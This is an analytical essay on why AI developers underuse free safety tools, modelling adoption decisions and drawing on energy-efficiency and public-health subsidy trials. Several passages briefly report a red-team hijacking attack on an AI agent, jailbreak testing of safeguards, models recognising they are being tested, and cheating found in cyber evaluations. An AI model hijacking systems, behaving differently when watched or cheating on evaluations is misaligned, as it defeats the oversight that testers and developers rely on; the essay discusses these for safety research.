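# Subsidizing AI safety tools that developers do not believe in

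## Free safety tools and what it means for developers to use them

AI safety tools are software and services that help developers find out how their AI systems misbehave, or could. Many are free because governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund them, hoping that developers will test more than they would if they had to pay. A subsidy is a payment by a third party that lowers what a developer pays for a tool or service, and for a free tool it covers the full price. Some free tools have few users. One explanation is that developers doubt the tools are worth using. If so, making them free does not remove the main obstacle.

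Suppose a company of forty people sells insurers an assistant that answers customers' questions, using a language model rented from a larger firm. In March, a public institute offers the company a free safety test suite, with documentation and a contact address. An engineer downloads it, starts one test to check the installation, and goes back to a feature due that week. By September, nobody has opened the suite again. The institute has a record of the download but not of why the company stopped using the suite.

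### Three kinds of tool, and who pays for them

An evaluation suite is a set of tests, packaged with software to run and score them, that measures a model's capabilities or unsafe behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers one for free. It released Inspect, its software for building and scoring tests, in May 2024. According to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, the companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations in areas such as coding, reasoning and behaviour. UK AISI uses the term "suites" because no single test gives a full view of a model's risks.

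Interpretability tools analyse a model's internal computations to explain or detect behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a free set of these tools for Gemma 3, the company's family of openly downloadable models. The tools are mostly sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, ideally one per recognisable concept. One feature in the announcement seems to respond to online scams and fraudulent emails. Making the set required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which gives some idea of the expense.

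In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the faults. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the government team found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The full attack succeeded about half the time and could give an outsider remote control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

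Taxpayers fund Inspect and CAISI's testers, while Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope 2. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to develop evaluations. A public institute can build a test alone or with contractors. A public body, foundation or AI company can fund a third party to build it, or an AI company can build its own. The choice affects whether anyone will trust the result, because a company gains from a favourable score on its own product, and an outside group that depends on contracts from the companies it evaluates has a reason to please them.

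Anthropic developed Petri, a free toolbox in which one AI model, the auditor, puts another through simulated scenarios and a third scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy and similar faults. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Because Petri was already free, the transfer could make it more credible but not cheaper, so at least one funder has acted as though price were not the whole problem.

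### The same offer to different developers

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, while downstream developers build products on models that other companies train. Their needs differ enough that a tool can be valuable to one group and nearly useless to the other.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for abuse. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes such access as necessary to the work and the arrangement as voluntary.

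The insurance-assistant company has none of this to hand over. It can change the assistant's instructions, filters, access to data or model supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. In Singapore, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) matches companies in this position with specialist testers to test their AI applications, "not the underlying foundation models". Its list of risks begins with false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* is also aimed at companies without a red team, and offers an open-source scanner and free security assessments of AI systems already in use.

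A company that rents a model over the internet normally can't use a free interpretability tool, because it has no access to the model's internals. A frontier developer does have access to its own model's internals, but the free tool may have been built for a different model. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3, so a rival would get mostly the method for free and would have to train a counterpart for its own model.

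### From download to decision

"Use" can mean anything from copying a file to cancelling a release. Five levels matter here, and outsiders see them unevenly.

| Level of use | What the developer does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | Copies the tool | A count, of uncertain meaning |
| Run once | Tries it on one model or product | Usually nothing |
| Run routinely | Applies it to each new model or version | What the developer chooses to disclose |
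| Reported publicly | Publishes a result | A score, with more or less of its context |
| Able to change a decision | Lets a result alter training, release or deployment | Seldom more than the developer's own account |

A single setting can determine whether a tool that runs routinely also affects decisions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* (2026) describes RAMPART, a free framework that automatically runs developer-written attack scenarios on every change to an agent's code. Each test passes or fails, and a team can configure its build system to block changes that fail. Turning on the block makes this decision use, because the results can alter what the team ships. If the team turns the block off and ignores the results, the tests run just as often but the use is nominal, meaning that the tool runs and no decision depends on it.

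Developers need not move through these levels in order. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was a single exercise, but it led to a change in the product within a day. A company could also publish scores for years without a release ever depending on one. For frontier developers, the effect of a result depends largely on their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to precautions as their models become more dangerous. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. If a framework sets no threshold or gives no one the power to stop a release, the developer has no agreed response to a bad result.

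Download counts are poor evidence even for the lower levels. Automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so one team can produce thousands of downloads without reading a single result. Counts can also understate use, since a company that copies a tool once to an internal server may run it daily for a year but register as one download. Some schemes conceal use by design. Participants in the Singapore sandbox publish limited details of how they tested, but only the company and its tester see the results.

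Published scores don't reliably show which developers have run a safety test. A developer can run a test without publishing the score. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through pre-release testing and that a report was coming. A published score can also come from someone other than the developer, since anyone can test a model whose weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's own measurements of the hacking abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

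When a developer does publish safety results, it may choose which ones to include. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI has the final say over which parts of an outside evaluator's report go into its system cards, the documents it issues with new models. The same review notes that some external tests finished only after broad internal deployment, too late to affect the decision to deploy internally. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most AI companies report results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both, so readers cannot compare the danger with and without them.

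The score itself may also be inaccurate. Models can often tell that they are being tested, and their behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios, three months after the tool's release. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has also shown that raising the limit on computing power changes the capability that a test measures. Developers therefore have some good reasons to distrust published scores.

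### Five explanations for low use

The first possible reason developers don't use a safety tool is the supplier's fee. This can't explain why they leave a wholly free tool unused, but "free" often covers only part of the work. The organisers of the Singapore sandbox provide guidance and introductions for free, but the testing firm may charge, and in 2025 the organisers were still working towards partial funding for those fees. Mozilla gives away its scanner with 179 community tests, but reserves nearly 500 others, built on techniques not yet public, for its managed Enterprise edition.

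Adopting a free tool still takes staff time and integration work, can cause delays, and can expose faults or secrets. Developers also still pay the full bill for computing power. UK AISI wrote its playbook because Inspect alone is not enough. A team also needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage its calls to model providers, and machines to host models. The institute observes that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. OpenAI's work with UK AISI required custom configurations and roughly weekly meetings over several months. Small firms may not have the staff for such work. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the free frameworks that are easy to start with test only broad categories such as "toxicity", while a more adaptable one requires developers to write their own test data first.

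A developer doubts a tool when it thinks the tool is unlikely to find or prevent something that matters. This doubt can be mistaken, or it can be warranted by evidence on the tool's performance. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that these practitioners' way of thinking about risk overlooks the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. A company with unusual customers could reasonably conclude that a generic dataset will miss its problems. Toolmakers can also lose interest in a type of tool. The Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope 2 wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders). The team may have come to doubt these tools, but it may also have found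 something better to work on.

A developer may instead accept that the test measures what it is meant to measure, but think that the harm will not happen, or will not happen through its product. The insurance company might take this view of an excellent test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Better evidence of the test's accuracy would not change that view.

The last explanation is that the developer would benefit too little from using the tool. It believes in both the tool and the risk, but using the tool would delay its launch, and most of the gain in safety would go to other people. Thurnherr and colleagues single out risks "with externalised costs", such as catastrophic misuse, where the public would bear most of the damage.

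All five explanations fit the company that downloaded the suite in March. The tests it needed may have been in a paid edition, or adapting the suite may have required two weeks of an engineer's time that the company could not spare. The engineer may have read the test questions, found nothing resembling an insurance claim, and decided that the suite would miss the faults that mattered. The head of engineering may have thought the harms far-fetched. Or everyone may have agreed that the suite was good and the danger real, but not used it because no customer had ever asked about it. In each case, the institute would see one download and then hear nothing. Asking the company would help only somewhat, because it might say "we had no time" out of politeness, whatever the real reason.

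### The claim in three premises

The case against subsidising tools that developers do not believe in needs three premises:

1. Developers make little use of the free tools.
2. Doubt about the tools is the reason.
3. A subsidy leaves that doubt in place.

The first premise is false as a statement about every tool and every developer. Anthropic says it has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Beaumont (2025), UK AISI's director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world use the institute's tools. Neither statement shows how often a result changes a decision, and both come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The premise has to specify a tool, a type of developer and a level of use before anyone can check it.

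There are four other explanations that compete with the second premise, and more than one can apply at once. A team that thinks a suite has a modest chance of finding something may run it if that takes an afternoon but refuse if it takes two weeks. Doubt and effort both contribute to the refusal, so a funder could get the team to run the suite by reducing either.

A free tool lets developers test whether it works, so the third premise is less obvious than it sounds, even though a lower price is itself no evidence either way. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then replaced its in-house framework with it. Such a trial can remove a developer's doubts or confirm them, but the developers with the strongest doubts are the least likely to spend three months on one.

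## When a lower price changes the decision to adopt

A developer deciding whether to adopt a safety tool has to weigh a benefit it may never receive against costs it will certainly pay. Let *q* be the developer's belief that the tool works, expressed as a probability, and *B* what the developer itself would gain if it does. The expected benefit is then *qB*. Against this stand the fee, *c*, and the non-price cost, *h*, which is everything else that adoption costs, such as staff time and delay. A subsidy, *s*, offsets some or all of the fee. The developer adopts if

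*qB* − *h* − *c* + *s* > 0

In this simple version, the developer is a single decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes, and a tool that doesn't work is worth nothing. *B* depends on the developer's opinion of the danger, because a developer who thinks a harm is unlikely expects to gain little by preventing it.

### Two belief thresholds

A hypothetical company sells hospitals an assistant for answering patients' messages. A working safety tool would be worth $2 million to the company, mostly in contracts it would otherwise lose after a bad failure. The fee is $100,000 and the non-price cost is $150,000. At full price the total cost is $250,000, so the company adopts only if *q* is above 12.5%, the point at which *q* times $2 million equals $250,000. If a funder pays the fee, $150,000 of cost remains and the threshold falls to 7.5%.

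| Belief that the tool works | Expected benefit | Net gain at full price | Net gain when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | −$150,000 | −$50,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | −$50,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% | $300,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

The subsidy changes the decision only if the company puts the chance that the tool works between 7.5% and 12.5%. A more confident company would have bought the tool anyway and saves the fee, and a more doubtful one still won't adopt it. The number of extra adoptions therefore depends on how many developers fall in that range, which average belief predicts poorly. If half of all developers are nearly sure that a tool works and the other half are nearly sure that it doesn't, making it free changes almost nobody's decision.

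Reducing the non-price cost lowers the threshold further. If better documentation and ready-made integrations halved *h* to $75,000, the free tool would be worth adopting at any belief above 3.75%, and the company with *q* = 5% would come out $25,000 ahead even though its belief had not changed. Some of the best measurements of such non-price costs come from a trial of free home weatherization.

A funder could also give the tool away and pay developers to adopt it. The company with *q* = 5% would need a little over $50,000. The effect of this payment depends on what the funder can check. Suppose that $30,000 of the $150,000 non-price cost goes on installing and running the tool, and the other $120,000 on investigating its results, fixing faults and delaying releases. If the funder pays on proof of installation, the company can spend $30,000, collect the payment and ignore the results. Acting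 on them would cost another $120,000 for an expected benefit of $100,000. A larger payment wouldn't change this, because the company receives it either way. Only a company with *q* above 6% would act on the results.

There is still a good argument for charging nothing, even if it converts no doubters, because another copy of existing software costs almost nothing. A $100,000 fee keeps out a company with *q* = 10%, which would gain $50,000 from using the tool, and excluding that company saves almost nothing. This applies less to red teaming, where each engagement takes skilled people's time.

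### Benefits that go to other people

So far the company has counted only its own gains. Suppose a working tool would be worth $10 million in total, $2 million to the company and $8 million to the hospitals and their patients. At *q* = 5%, the expected total benefit is $500,000, well above the $150,000 non-price cost. But the company's share of that benefit is only $100,000, so it would still lose $50,000 by adopting. The company may be entirely right that the tool probably won't work, but the tool is still worth trying because the total benefit would be so large if it did.

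This is the standard economic case for a subsidy, and it holds even if no one is mistaken. A funder that pays the company $60,000 to use the tool properly produces an expected $400,000 of benefit for other people. But those people benefit only if the company acts on what the tool finds, so the funder has to pay for that action and needs some way to verify it.

Because a tool's private benefit can be smaller than its social benefit, low use is also weak evidence that a company doubts the tool works. Suppose a second company is 80% sure the tool works but would gain only $125,000 if it did, because its customers would never trace a failure back to it. Its expected benefit is $100,000, the same as that of the company with *q* = 5% and *B* = $2 million. Both refuse the free tool and both would accept the same payment to adopt it, so an observer who varied only the price could not tell which one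 doubts the tool.

Evidence that the tool works would affect the two companies differently. If a convincing test doubled the doubtful company's estimate of the chance that it works to 10%, that company would adopt the free tool. The confident company would still refuse even if it became certain, because its $125,000 benefit would be less than the $150,000 cost of using the tool. A funder would have to change that company's incentives to get it to adopt.

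*Externalities, Internalities, and the Targeting of Energy Policy* (Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky, 2012) models a similar problem, in which people choose between an efficient product and a wasteful one, such as two cars with different fuel consumption. If buyers judge their fuel savings correctly and pollution is the only problem, the best policy in the model is a tax on energy equal to the damage it does, with no subsidy for efficient cars. A subsidy can get people to buy the right car, but they will still drive it too much, because the price of fuel doesn't include the damage that burning it does to other people.

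A subsidised safety tool has the same weakness, because the subsidy lowers what the developer pays for the tool but doesn't change what it loses by releasing a dangerous product. Making developers pay for the harm their products cause would raise *B*, which would affect both whether they adopt a tool and whether they act on its results. This is difficult because some of the harms that matter most are rare, hard to trace to one product, or larger than any company could pay for.

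### Buyers who misjudge the benefit

The case for a subsidy changes if buyers make mistakes. In the model of Allcott and colleagues, a buyer who judges correctly chooses the efficient product when its energy savings exceed its extra price. A buyer who undervalues the savings counts only a fraction of them, perhaps without realising it, and so may reject a product that would save money. The loss such buyers cause themselves is called an "internality", by analogy with an externality, a loss imposed on others.

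If all buyers make the same mistake, a single subsidy can offset it. Suppose the efficient product costs $100 more and every buyer expects only 75% of the actual savings. Someone who would save exactly $100 expects to save $75, so a $25 subsidy makes up the difference. If pollution is taxed separately, that subsidy leads everyone to the choice they would have made with accurate beliefs.

When buyers differ, no single subsidy is right for all of them, and the best compromise depends on which buyers respond to it. Suppose some buyers see the full savings and others see only half. The formula gives an optimal subsidy of about $9 on the $100 difference if nine in ten of the extra buyers whom a slightly larger subsidy attracts judge the savings correctly, and about $47 if nine in ten of them undervalue the savings. The average mistake in the whole population could be the same in both cases.

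Buyers who most underestimate a product's benefits may respond least to a subsidy. A buyer who sees almost no benefit in an energy-efficient product will ignore any subsidy that leaves it noticeably more expensive than the alternative. Doubtful buyers may also never hear of the offer. Allcott and colleagues cite a large electric utility's market research, which found that just over a third of residential customers didn't know about its generous rebates and loans. They suspect that people who give little thought to energy costs also give little thought to energy subsidies, and they note that some utilities advertise new programmes to past participants. The same could easily happen with AI safety tools. An institute that announces a free evaluation suite at safety conferences will mostly reach companies that already employ people to run evaluations.

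Even in energy, where savings show up on a monthly bill, researchers disagree about how often buyers undervalue them. Allcott and colleagues report a review of 25 studies of how car buyers value fuel costs. Twelve suggested that buyers undervalue these costs, eight that the average buyer values them about right, and five that buyers overvalue them. Low sales don't prove that buyers are making a mistake either. At the time of the paper, only 11% of the bulbs in American homes were compact fluorescents, although lower bills quickly make up for their higher price. Buyers may have overlooked the savings, or they may have reasonably rejected the bulbs because they disliked the light, the slow start or the risk of releasing mercury when a bulb broke.

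The researchers ran a field experiment at a large home-improvement retailer. They randomly varied the size of a rebate for the bulbs and separately gave shoppers information designed to correct their beliefs about energy costs. They used the rebate to measure how shoppers responded to price, and the information to measure how far shoppers had undervalued the bulbs beforehand, which a trial that varied only the rebate would have missed.

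For safety tools, a funder needs to know both what developers believe and what the evidence supports. If a fair reading of the evidence supports a 10% chance that a tool works and the hospital-assistant company puts it at 5%, the company is turning down an expected gain of $50,000, and a payment could correct the error. If the evidence supports 5%, the same payment gets the company to adopt a tool that it rightly expects to lose money on. The benefit to patients can justify that payment, but the company's ignorance can't. Safety tools have had too few independent tests for a funder to assume that developers who doubt them are mistaken.

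### What a developer learns from using a free tool

Using a free tool might also change *q* itself, depending on what the developer gets to see.

Suppose harm follows 2% of the company's releases without the tool and 1% with a tool that works. The company starts with a probability *q* of 5% that the tool works, or odds of 1 to 19, then makes 20 releases with it and sees no harm. The chance of that record is 82% if the tool works (0.99²⁰) and 67% if it doesn't (0.98²⁰). The first is about 1.23 times the second, so the odds rise to 1.23 to 19, and *q* rises from 5% to about 6%.

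The company would need 43 harm-free releases before *q* passed the 7.5% at which a free tool is worth adopting. At one release a month, that would take more than three and a half years. A single harmful release would halve the company's odds that the tool works, cancelling the effect of nearly 70 harm-free ones. Even if the tool works, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one harmful release among the 43. So a developer can use an effective tool for years and have almost no reason to become more confident in it.

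A confirmed fault is much better evidence. If the tool finds a real flaw in the assistant, and such a discovery is ten times more likely if the tool works than if it doesn't, the odds that the tool works go from 1:19 to 10:19. The company's belief rises from 5% to about 34%, far above both thresholds. But the discovery may count for little if the company's engineers think the flaw is trivial or an artefact of the test.

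This makes a short trial more valuable than the adoption formula implies. Suppose a working tool finds a confirmed fault in half of all short trials and a useless one does so in a twentieth. The company with *q* = 5% then has about a 7% chance of seeing a confirmed fault. If it sees one, adopting the free tool becomes worth about $540,000 to it, so the trial has an expected value of about $39,000. A company that would refuse to adopt the tool should therefore still agree to a trial costing $20,000 in staff time, but not if it had to pay the $100,000 fee first. If the supplier charged only companies that kept the tool after the trial, the trial would still be worth about $32,000, so a temporary free licence provides most of the incentive to run a trial that a permanent one would.

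This has two limits. A trial that finds nothing lowers the company's belief, in this example from 5% to 2.7%. A trial's value also falls quickly as doubt grows. A company with *q* = 1% should spend no more than about $1,800 on one, which is probably less than the cost of installing the software.

The contrast between harm-free releases and confirmed faults helps to explain a pattern that Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and products spread, found in public health. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), Rogers argues that innovations spread slowly when they require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. For many such innovations, the reward is also invisible. A homeowner who fits an alarm and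 has no burglary can't know whether there would have been one without it.

According to Rogers's *Diffusion of innovations* (2003), people adopt an innovation faster when it seems better than what they already have, suits their values and needs, is easy to understand, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see. In an early study he cites, every Iowa farmer interviewed had adopted hybrid seed corn by first planting it on part of his land, which let him compare two fields after one season. A developer that tries a safety tool on one product does not get as clear a result unless the tool finds a fault.

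Better evidence doesn't always bring quick adoption, either. According to Rogers, the English captain James Lancaster gave sailors on one of his four ships lemon juice every day in 1601. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy didn't adopt citrus fruit for its crews until 1795, 48 years after a naval physician, James Lind, had confirmed the result in a second experiment. Scurvy was so common that one voyage should have been persuasive, but rival remedies had their own supporters, Captain Cook's reports did not favour citrus, and Lind was not prominent in naval medicine. The Navy readily accepted new ships and guns during the same period.

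Evidence changes *q* only if it reaches the person who decides and that person trusts its source. Rogers reports that most people judge an innovation mainly by what others like themselves tell them about it, and that scientific studies matter more to the earliest adopters. One company's account of a serious fault that a free tool had found might therefore persuade its competitors more than a benchmark paper would. But companies have obvious reasons not to publish such accounts.

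Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed people in Finland about renting a solar panel in a shared park or buying an all-solar electricity contract. They expected the preventive purpose of solar power, avoiding climate change, to make people less willing to sign up, but it had a positive effect on intentions, and a larger one than any other factor they measured. This need not contradict Rogers, who compared preventive innovations with other kinds, while the survey compared people's opinions of one product. Preventive products could well spread slowly in general even if the people who believe most in the prevention are the keenest buyers. The 284 usable responses also came from people who chose to answer a survey on an electricity company's website, and they reported their intentions without having to pay for anything.

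### Whether a zero price suggests low quality

If a buyer knows why a tool's price is lower, for instance because taxpayers have already paid, the price is no evidence about the tool. A buyer who doesn't know the reason may suspect that the tool isn't good, since a supplier with a good product would charge for it. The subsidy then lowers both *c* and *q*, which have opposite effects on the decision to adopt.

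A small loss of confidence can cancel the effect of a subsidy. If the hospital-assistant company starts with *q* = 8%, it won't pay the full price, but it would expect to gain $10,000 from the free tool. If the price of zero lowers its belief to 7%, it expects to lose $10,000 and declines. A company that would have bought the tool at full price turns down the free version only if its belief falls from above 12.5% to below 7.5%, which is a much larger drop. Free distribution is therefore most likely to fail with the hesitant developers whom the subsidy was supposed to win over.

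The best-known experiments on charging for useful products come from public health in poorer countries. Researchers in that field have debated two other ways a price might increase use. It could screen out people who would take the product but not use it. It could also create a sunk-cost effect, in which people use a product more because they have paid for it. To separate the two, researchers need to compare people who accepted the same offer but ended up paying different amounts.

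Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, tested for screening and sunk-cost effects by selling a chlorine solution for purifying drinking water door to door in Zambia. They found substantial screening and no consistent sign of a sunk-cost effect. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, a 10% higher offer price was associated with 4% more use among buyers, but fewer households bought the product and total use fell.

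The experiment doesn't directly test whether people take a low price as a sign of low quality. Some of the extra use among buyers at higher prices could in principle reflect a better opinion of the chlorine, but if so, the effect was too small to make up for the lost sales. Households buying a bottle at the door are also very different from companies choosing software. Engineers use free software every day and can inspect its code, and Apollo Research adopted Inspect even though it was free. Less experienced buyers may rely more on price, but the evidence here gives no strong reason to think AI developers avoid safety tools because they are free.

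Screening may matter more for funders. A fee discourages companies that expect little from a tool, so those that pay it are more likely to use it. When the tool is free, curious people download it too, so the share of downloads that lead to regular use will probably fall even if the number of regular users rises. A subsidy can therefore succeed even if few downloads lead to regular use. Charging a fee would raise that share, but it would also turn away the companies with beliefs between 7.5% and 12.5% that would have used the tool.

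### Adopting a tool to satisfy someone else

All of this assumes that a developer adopts a safety tool for the safety it provides. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, questions that assumption. Redwood often analyses developers as if they had a limited budget for safety and spent it on the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. The essay argues that this approach works well for a developer that shares the analyst's concerns but is under competitive pressure. It can also work when concerned employees negotiate directly with their company, since the employees choose what to ask for.

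Lowering the price of a safety tool works badly when the pressure to adopt it comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm critical staff will choose the measures that calm them at the lowest cost. Outside assessors who have to justify their conclusions to an important audience will concentrate on what they can defend to that audience, and so will the company. Legislators who require particular measures have to choose them in advance, partly for how easily an outsider can verify them. In each case, how much a technique improves safety has much less effect on whether a company adopts it.

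The adoption formula can include this as one more term, *a*, for the approval that the developer gains by adopting, whether or not the tool works. If approval is worth $100,000 to the company and *q* = 5%, the company now expects to gain $50,000 from the free tool and adopts it, even though it still thinks the tool will almost certainly fail. High use is therefore no better evidence that developers believe in a tool than low use is that they doubt it.

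The desire for approval can also lead a company to install the tool without acting on its results. If installation alone satisfies staff and critics, the company can spend $30,000 and receive goodwill worth $100,000, for a gain of $70,000. Acting on the results would reduce that gain to $50,000. It becomes the better choice if the people applying the pressure can see whether results affect releases and withhold their approval when they don't. Redwood Research notes that employees can judge whether the company is complying because they work there, whereas an outside critic may see only a press release.

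Rogers describes a health worker who spent two years trying to persuade the 200 families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, and succeeded with 11. Most of the others did not believe in germs. One woman who did boil her water followed a local custom that prescribed boiled water for the sick, and another, in Rogers's view, mainly wanted the health worker's approval. Boiling killed the germs whatever their reasons. But an evaluation suite protects people only if somebody reads the results and changes the product, and a company that runs it just to please others can easily skip those steps.

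Redwood Research bases this argument on experience and gives no data on how often companies act for such reasons. Still, the argument suggests that funders should consider more than cost and effectiveness when choosing what to subsidise. Redwood favours techniques that outsiders can check and that still work when the company applying them is not very sincere. It also thinks persuasion can help when a developer wants the same things but thinks the risk is lower. Good evidence can then change what the developer is willing to do, and the developer may even be grateful for it.

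## Field trials and records of subsidised home energy efficiency

Many homeowners could apparently save money by insulating their homes but never do. Economists use the term "energy-efficiency gap" for the difference between the energy-saving investments that appear to pay for themselves and those that people make. They have debated for decades whether the gap is real, and very similar arguments can be made about unused safety tools. Energy researchers have a large advantage over people studying safety tools, because they can offer people a free product and read the meter afterwards.

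### Whether the gap exists

On one account, the investments are good, but market failures and mistakes stop people from making them. A landlord who chooses the boiler doesn't pay the tenant's gas bill. A family may be unable to borrow, not know what insulation would save, or give little weight to later costs. These problems give governments a reason to intervene.

On the other account, the investments are worse than they look, because payback calculations usually leave out the disruption and the time spent finding a contractor, and may overstate the savings. In *The Energy-Efficiency Gap* (1994), Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins distinguished such drawbacks from market failures. Someone who turns down an investment because of these drawbacks may be choosing sensibly.

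In *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (2012), Hunt Allcott and Michael Greenstone reviewed the evidence and found little support for the claim that the energy efficiency gap is large and widespread. In *Advances in Evaluating Energy Efficiency Policies and Programs* (2017), Gillingham, Keyes and Palmer found that only some kinds of programme looked highly cost-effective.

The dispute lasted partly because so many of the promised savings were estimated with engineering models. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) cites a survey of American states with significant efficiency programmes, which found that regulators in 81% of them measured the savings with engineering estimates made in advance. The three economists ran a large field trial in Michigan to find out who would accept a free retrofit and how much energy it would save.

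### A free retrofit in Michigan

The Weatherization Assistance Program, which the US government has run since 1976, pays for energy improvements in low-income homes. During the trial, homeowners with incomes up to twice the poverty line could apply. The average retrofit cost about $5,150, and households paid nothing. Contractors insulated the attic in 85% of the homes, sealed draughts in 76%, insulated walls in 44% and replaced the furnace in 34%. About $1,000 of the money went on other work to make the job safe, such as rewiring.

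To get a retrofit, a household had to submit utility bills, proof of earnings, social security cards for everyone in the home and the deeds to the house. It then joined a waiting list, sometimes for more than a year. An inspector then did an energy audit, measuring the house and entering the results into software that projected the savings from each possible improvement. The government paid only for improvements whose projected savings at least covered their cost.

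The economists couldn't refuse anyone a federal benefit, so they randomised encouragement to apply for it. They picked about a quarter of 34,161 households that seemed eligible at random, and the others could still apply on their own. A firm that specialises in door-to-door campaigns made nearly 7,000 first visits and 23,500 automated calls to the chosen households, and distributed more than 15,000 door hangers and postcards. Its staff, many of them hired from the same communities, then made about 9,000 personal calls and 2,700 further visits to help people gather documents and fill in forms. They also drove some applicants to the agency's office.

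| Stage reached | Households left alone | Encouraged households |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2% | 15% |
| Received an energy audit | About 1% | About 6% |
| Received the retrofit | Under 1% | Almost 6% |

The campaign grew larger than planned because early results were weak and the team raised more money to keep going. The campaign eventually cost about $475,000, or $55 for each encouraged household and roughly $1,050 for each retrofit completed in that group. The team estimated that 15% of the households that completed retrofits would have done so without encouragement, so each extra retrofit cost about $1,240 in persuasion and help.

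The last row of the table understates demand because more than half of the encouraged applicants never got a retrofit, many of them for reasons other than a change of mind. Some were ineligible, some had asbestos in the house, and the agencies could not finish all the work they had planned before the stimulus money expired in March 2012. The application rate is a better measure of interest, but it was also low. Staff spoke in person with almost two-thirds of the encouraged households, and fewer than a quarter of those applied.

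### Effort or disbelief

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, read these results as consistent with large non-monetary burdens. The campaign removed some of the effort, but a household still had to decide to take part, deal with the staff, meet contractors and live with a construction crew in the house. Fowlie et al. suggest that these burdens may have outweighed the expected benefit for most households.

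Disbelief in the benefits may have kept some families from applying, but a refusal shows only that the expected benefit (*qB* in the adoption formula) was smaller than the hassle (*h*), and nobody measured either one. One family might expect to save $20 a month but be unable to face a week of builders. Its neighbours might not mind builders but think insulation makes no difference in an old house, or suspect that an offer of free building work is a swindle. The trial would record both families as not applying. Fowlie and colleagues (2018) list low expected benefits as a possible cause, along with the burden of applying and doubt that an application would lead to anything.

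The rise in applications is equally hard to interpret, because every encouraged household received the same mixture of information and practical help. Some people may have applied because a trusted neighbour convinced them that the programme was genuine, and others because someone helped with their paperwork. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to give one random group measured bills from similar homes, a second group help with the forms, and a third group both, and to ask people beforehand what they expected to save. Allcott and Taubinsky's light-bulb experiment came closer to this by varying the rebate and the information separately.

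Some indirect evidence suggests that the effort of applying put people off. In the 2015 comparison by Fowlie and colleagues, 38% of the encouraged participants had an elderly person at home, against 28% of those who applied without encouragement, and older people may well find the forms harder. The encouraged participants also had less to gain, with projected savings of $1.81 per dollar spent, compared with $2.07 for the others. This is what one would expect if paperwork had deterred people for whom the retrofit was only moderately attractive. But paperwork would also deter people who doubted the savings, since a small obstacle is enough to stop someone who expects little.

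Fowlie suggests another possibility in an article for the London School of Economics' blog on American politics. People have limited attention, so a household may sensibly ignore an offer without forming a view about insulation. She admits that insulating the bare rafters of her own roof has never been her top priority. She also warns against generalising from one programme, because changing a light bulb takes far less thought than a retrofit.

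### Measured savings in Michigan

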